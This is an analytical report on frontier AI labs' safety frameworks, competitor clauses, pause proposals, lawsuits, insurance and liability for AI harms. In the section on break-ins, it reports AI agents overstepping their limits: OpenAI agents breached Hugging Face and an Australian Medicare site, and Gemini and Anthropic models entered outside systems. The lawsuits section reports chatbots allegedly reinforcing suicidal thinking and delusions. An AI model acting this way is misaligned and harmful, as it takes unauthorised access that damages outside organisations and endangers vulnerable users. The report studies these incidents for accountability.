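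Voluntary frameworks have also influenced the law. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation, including for not following their own frameworks. But some labs have written documents to comply with these laws that are separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. A lab could therefore break a promise in its better-known voluntary policy without breaking the law.

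### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can release a model that reaches "High", the level below "Critical", only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

The competitor clause applies if another lab releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards against that type of danger, but only if it:

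- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other lab's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are fairly strict, and the second should prevent OpenAI from using the clause in secret. But even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a careless rival, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this.

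*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, finds the 2025 text clearer than the 2023 one but concludes it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical abilities in cyberattacks. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had not broken a promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but one of its models may have reached Critical before the company settled the rules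 for that level.

OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% more computing power, Constantin reports. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for serving customers. It is also unclear who does the work the framework requires. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

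### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls that update the policy's most significant yet.

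Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes three situations in which rivals' behaviour determines what Anthropic must do. The last row of the table shows a situation that none of the three covers.

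| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
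| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise, although Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, making training 81 times as effective.

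In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test requires actual progress to speed up. If AI tools greatly accelerated research but a shortage of chips slowed it by the same amount, the model would not meet the test. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, but it means the promises to delay could take effect later than under a broader definition. The policy also doesn't define a "significant lead", which leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement in an industry where leads are usually short.

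Anthropic says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This statement is the clearest written evidence that competition changed a lab's safety rules, because the lab gives competition as the reason.

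However, Anthropic also gives reasons that would apply even if it had no competitors. It found that tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. No single company could provide some of the safeguards that the old policy might have required. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers impossible at present, and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies.

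Anthropic says it chose to change its policy openly rather than define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The company therefore weakened a promise because of what competitors might do later, which is different from skipping a test in response to something a competitor has already done.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic abandoned commitments it had asked people to rely on. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, replies in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other labs did not keep similar commitments. A footnote in the 2024 text did contain such a warning, but Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and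 that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which independent experts must review in some circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. These rules could make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but they don't require it to stop because of one. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, but doesn't need its consent.

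### Whether competitor clauses leave anyone bound

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, ties its rules to competitors less directly. Its strictest rules apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so they might not apply to Meta's model if a competitor's already gave criminals the same help. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on numerical limits. For example, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it should refuse, and lie less than half the time on a standard honesty test. Outsiders can check limits like these, though the second is very lax.

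Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all published their clauses or tests within about six months of Anthropic's 2024 footnote. The spread of competitor clauses may be evidence that labs copy one another's exceptions, just as the spread of frameworks may be evidence that they copy one another's good practice. In both cases, the labs may instead have reached the same idea independently.

The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse. A criminal needs only one capable model, so if a careless lab has released one, a second lab that holds back loses customers and protects few people. The argument is weaker for accidents, because each lab's models are a separate source of danger. If each of two labs has a 5% chance of losing control of its model, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If the second lab stops, that chance falls to 5%, even if the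 first carries on.

Critics reply that no lab is bound if every lab has a competitor clause, but this depends on the wording. If every lab followed OpenAI's clause, none could lower its safeguards first, because each would have to wait for another to release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Safeguards would start to fall only if some lab had no such clause or ignored it. Each of the others could then lower its safeguards to just above that lab's level, provided it judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

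Anthropic's policy has a different weakness. It commits Anthropic to delay only if it has a significant lead or a competitor has strong safety measures. If two evenly matched labs both adopted this policy and were about to build highly capable models that neither could show to be safe, neither would have promised to delay. If one of them did make its model safe, the other would have to match it. This situation resembles the middle range of hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

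### How well labs keep their promises

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first policy after a year and found several shortcomings, which it still lists on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

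Anthropic made a more questionable change in May 2025, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard. It reasoned that ASL-3 mainly concerned misuse by large numbers of users, which stolen copies of a model would affect little. That may be correct, but a promise is worth less if a lab can edit it shortly before it takes effect. Still, the same standard led Anthropic to build its classifiers, so the policy did change what the company did.

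In 2025, researchers led by a team at Stanford used public information to score 16 companies on how well they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, so a company with good but secret security would score the same as one with none.

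Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how they trained a model and tested its risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the companies assessed, so it doesn't prove that each lab became more secretive.

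The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades around D. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

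Google and Meta need outside capital much less than Anthropic and OpenAI do, yet both scored lower on the index. This is some evidence against the idea that the need for outside capital is the main reason for weak safety practices. But companies earn part of their score by publishing policies and answering questions, and a lab that needs investors and business customers may have more reason to do both. The scores also can't show whether a company that broke a commitment did so because of a rival.

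### Proposals to slow down together

Labs that won't promise to pause alone could agree to pause together. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Dario Amodei followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally.

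Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal. Altman's pledge is better evidence for a race to the top than the frameworks of 2024 and 2025, because a lab matched its rival's specific promise without a government deadline. But the promise committed the labs to fairly little, since evaluators can report a danger but can't stop a release. Later that month the companies had still not agreed on basic standards for such evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). By then OpenAI was proposing international technical standards, but it said they should not become a system of licences or compulsory pre-release tests.

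On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gan expects it to do little to slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its promises, InfoCom reports.

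At the listing, Amodei made his broadest promise, which was to take as long as necessary over safety and not give in to business pressure. According to Hindustan Times, the promise covers both training and release. Taken literally, it goes further than the July version of Anthropic's policy because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But he did not say how safe a model would have to be or who would judge that. The public has no contract to enforce. Shareholders might be able to sue over a false statement, but American courts often treat promises this general as sales talk.

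On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove they have enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. It argues that careful labs are at a disadvantage without shared standards, and says that OpenAI's own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

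OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. The measure could reveal progress before a lab releases anything, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI names no threshold and leaves open who would enforce one, so its proposal doesn't yet oblige anyone to stop.

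In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a power to block training or release if safety falls behind. He also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build its successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares this wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

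Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would give American labs more time to be careful but also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

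Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day. Investors may have approved of the delay, but Common Dreams reports that the essay appeared on Monday night, after the market had closed, so the rise could have had another cause.

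InfoCom reports that Anthropic also plans to try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait four to six times as long. The difference may roughly indicate how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its competitors don't have to wait. It may also be smaller than it looks, because a company trying out a new procedure has good reason to start with a short version.

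## Who has borne the costs of harm and risk

A lab can keep all its promises and still have an accident. In 2026 the labs' own models broke into the systems of outside organisations, which had to investigate the breaches and repair the weaknesses. Families have also sued over deaths that they attribute to chatbots. It is often clear who suffered in these cases, but much less clear whether competition contributed to the harm.

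### Break-ins by the labs' own models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, was the first to publicly report a break-in to its systems, in mid-July. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the models were trying to solve a routine cybersecurity test, for which it had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what they could do. It also describes earlier warning signs. Its agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage on an internal system in early July. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that outside analysts blamed human error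 because OpenAI had not fully isolated the test. None of these explanations involves a rival or an investor. There is no evidence that a deadline kept OpenAI testing after the outage, though a lab in less of a hurry might have stopped.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing resources to help Hugging Face's users strengthen their defences. OpenAI confirmed that it had met him and promised to publish a report, but its reply, as Shah quotes it, did not mention the computing resources.

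Outsiders know more about a smaller break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent had been researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
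|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the statistics website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
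| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the incident, including at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first but should have informed those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a week before it emailed the agency, so the delay may have been convenient, but nothing in the published documents or Kwon's reported testimony connects the delay to the release.

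The agent retrieved aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The main burden was the time public servants spent responding. The agency's security staff worked overnight to confirm the weakness, the national signals intelligence agency joined the investigation, and the government set up a taskforce. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the reports don't mention any offer to pay for this work.

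The government bears some responsibility too. The website was an old system with a flaw that a human attacker could have used, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why the government had failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Some of the repair work was probably overdue. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites from AI agents. The advice is sensible, but following it means outsiders pay for protection against accidents at the labs as well as against criminals.

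OpenAI has also accepted consequences that it might have avoided. It reported the Medicare break-in, which Kwon agreed might never have come to light otherwise, although staff might have leaked it if the company had kept quiet. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the announcement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), it admitted that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

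OpenAI says its search for further incidents uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $45 million over three months. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". The harm mostly fell on others, however, and the organisations OpenAI notified have to check their own systems. Nobody has published a total for what those checks cost them.

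Other labs have had similar accidents. In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to the Ukrainian outlet BZH Life. Anthropic's models have also hacked other organisations' websites. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for cases involving Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report any such case within days of finding it. These accounts don't say who paid for the response or link the incidents to competition.

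### Lawsuits over harm to users

*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closest of any lawsuit to making the critics' whole case. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information about suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). They also allege that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If a court accepted all of this, it would have found that competition changed OpenAI's decision about the launch and that a user was harmed.

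OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. In its court response, it said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company has since added parental controls.

The family may struggle most to connect the hurried tests to the death. The tests that OpenAI staff described to the Washington Post were for catastrophic dangers, such as help with making weapons. Another month of the same tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would behave in long conversations with a distressed teenager. The family's case would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that the company had planned tests of such conversations and dropped them, or that managers had ignored a warning. The case has no publicly known verdict or settlement.

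ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that seven more suits followed in November 2025, with the plaintiffs again arguing that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safety. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the families, announced another three in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that in one of these, the boy's parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death and did not alert anyone after he brought up suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a separate suit, in which parents allege that the chatbot gave their daughter a schedule for coming off the medicine that kept her alive. The reported allegations in these two cases are about what ChatGPT did and include nothing about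 a rival or a rushed launch.

Users are less clearly outsiders than Hugging Face or the Australian government, because they choose to use the product, and an adult who knows the risks can decide whether to accept them. This argument is weaker for a child or for someone who is losing touch with reality, and no user can see which tests a lab skipped.

The death of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman is a clearer case of alleged harm to an outsider. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. The son's estate also accuses OpenAI of putting profit ahead of users' safety. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the son's estate to proceed with its suit alongside the mother's, which a state court had combined with a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug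 on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and later asked the court to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October over alleged harm to users, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models that OpenAI cannot show to be aligned with human values. Florida's request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

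### How the law returns costs to the labs

Victims can recover their losses through tort law, which makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause. They generally have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) explains that California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. But victims still have to prove that the system caused the harm, which is difficult when a person who died was already ill or a criminal could have used several models.

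In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders now work at Google, agreed to settle five cases brought by families of young people. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available, so outsiders can't tell how much of the harm the companies paid for. While under pressure the previous autumn, Character.AI had announced that it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

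The best example of outsiders making a lab pay is Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case that authors brought over its use of their books. The authors had advantages that most victims of AI lack. They could show which books Anthropic had copied, and American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim damages without proving how much money they lost.

Fines could also make carelessness more expensive, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier lab. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran, or about $1 million every twelve minutes. The state collects the fines and doesn't have to pass them on to the victims.

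### Why insurers are wary

Insurers can make a company pay for risk before an accident happens, by charging it more if it is careless or refusing to cover it until it improves. Some insurers that cover errors by AI systems first test how often a system makes them. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, compares this testing to an audit.

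The labs have found little insurance for their largest risks. In October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), although one person said the figure was much lower. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers estimate that the biggest AI companies face possible liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers have a commercial interest in large estimates.

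Shavell's theory suggests that a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure itself fully. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, however, says that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such insurance, so he has a reason to overstate demand, but if he is right, the shortage of insurers matters more than the labs' reluctance to buy cover.

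Insurers have trouble pricing these risks because they lack reliable data on past incidents, according to EconoFact. They also worry that many customers could suffer a loss at the same time. An insurer covering 10,000 unconnected houses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a year, can expect about ten fires. But one fault in an AI model that 10,000 businesses rely on could produce 10,000 claims in a day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not thousands of linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

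In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, although AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions across 49 states but had put few into practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

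These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a shop's chatbot gives advice that injures a customer, and the shop's policy excludes AI, the shop has to pay. If it can't, the customer may get nothing. A large company could demand that the lab promise to cover such losses, but a small shop would have little chance of getting one. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, represents the businesses that would lose their cover. It has told insurers that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes.

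### What the labs could pay themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle large claims, according to the same Financial Times report. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had raised about $60 billion at the time and that Anthropic was already using some of its own funds to help pay the copyright settlement. Using investors' money is better for victims than having no money available, and it makes shareholders bear the loss, but it gives no outside insurer a reason to inspect the lab's precautions.

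Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people may sue it over harm caused by its models and that its insurance may not be enough. It says that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. It adds that it may be unable to get some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, which would leave it "exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

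The table compares some of these sums with what Anthropic has and with a hypothetical disaster.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance for new AI risks, 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's cash after its listing (rough estimate) | $210 billion |
| A million deaths, at $1 million each | $1 trillion |
| Anthropic's market value when trading opened | About $2 trillion |
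| A million deaths, at $10 million each | $10 trillion |

The cash estimate adds the $81.3 billion that Moran says the listing raised to Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion before it. Anthropic could therefore pay many times over for an accident that did $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, compensation for a million deaths would far exceed Anthropic's cash and would be at least five times what the whole company was worth. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors, including the suppliers to which it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars.

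For the richest labs, limited liability matters mainly in the worst disasters. These labs can afford to pay for smaller accidents, so if victims go uncompensated, it is more likely because they cannot prove their case.

### Attempts to change who pays

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter in which Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for the bill to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement before one. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably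 outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, although his company would have had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The labs took different sides even though all of them would have faced new legal risks, which is evidence against the idea that companies always resist paying for harm. Their motives may have been mixed, since a company with strong safeguards can gain from a law that forces its rivals to match its safeguards.

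The same division appears in political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. These sums show that some investors and lab leaders care strongly about the rules, but the campaigns are more about regulation in general than liability for accidents. A company can also have an honest reason to prefer one national law to fifty state laws. Democrats, who favour more regulation, won back control of Congress in November, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*, so the rules may change.

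Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses beyond what companies or insurers can bear. Victims would then be more likely to receive compensation, but taxpayers would carry part of the labs' risk. Unless the labs paid a fair price for this protection, they would have less reason to be careful.

The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested a way to make executives pay. Companies buy insurance to protect directors and senior managers from personal liability. Under the voluntary White House accord, staff would report safety problems internally, and Sacks argued that insurers could sometimes use such a report to deny this cover. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but they might also have a reason to discourage staff from writing it down.

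OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report AI security incidents. Such a law would have given the Medicare agency an earlier warning and would cost the labs far less than paying for every affected organisation's repairs.

### Risk that leaves no bill

The harm documented so far is much smaller than the harm people fear. Suppose releasing a model early adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. On average, that decision kills 100 people. But in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the early release causes no disaster, so no victims sue, no insurer pays a claim, and the lab keeps the profit. If the disaster does happen, the lab may not survive to pay damages.

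Nobody can measure well how likely AI is to cause a disaster, so the size of the risk to outsiders is uncertain. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, while some forecasters consider such a disaster very unlikely. Insurers' reluctance to cover AI doesn't settle the question, since it may reflect missing data as much as great danger. Outsiders may also gain from better AI, so someone who expects large benefits and little danger could conclude that faster releases help outsiders on balance.

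*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the prospectus for treating harm to other people only as a possible cost to shareholders. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm everyone else. Securities law does not require a prospectus to cover this, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the proposal fits its legal purpose better than it would fit an ordinary company's. The statement would make the risk more visible but would not compensate anyone for it.

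On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. They argue that the companies have broken the state's unfair competition law by endangering the public and interfering with other people's computer systems. Athrappully reports that the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI accuses the companies of continuing to race while admitting that they cannot reliably control their models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

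The groups do not have to show that competition caused the danger, so a victory would not prove that part of the critics' argument. They say they have already had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with harm from AI, though this loss is small compared with the catastrophes they fear.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's one-in-four estimate and Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation. Anthropic had already told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If courts treat such warnings as admissions, lab leaders will have a reason to stop making them, and the public will know less about the risks it bears.
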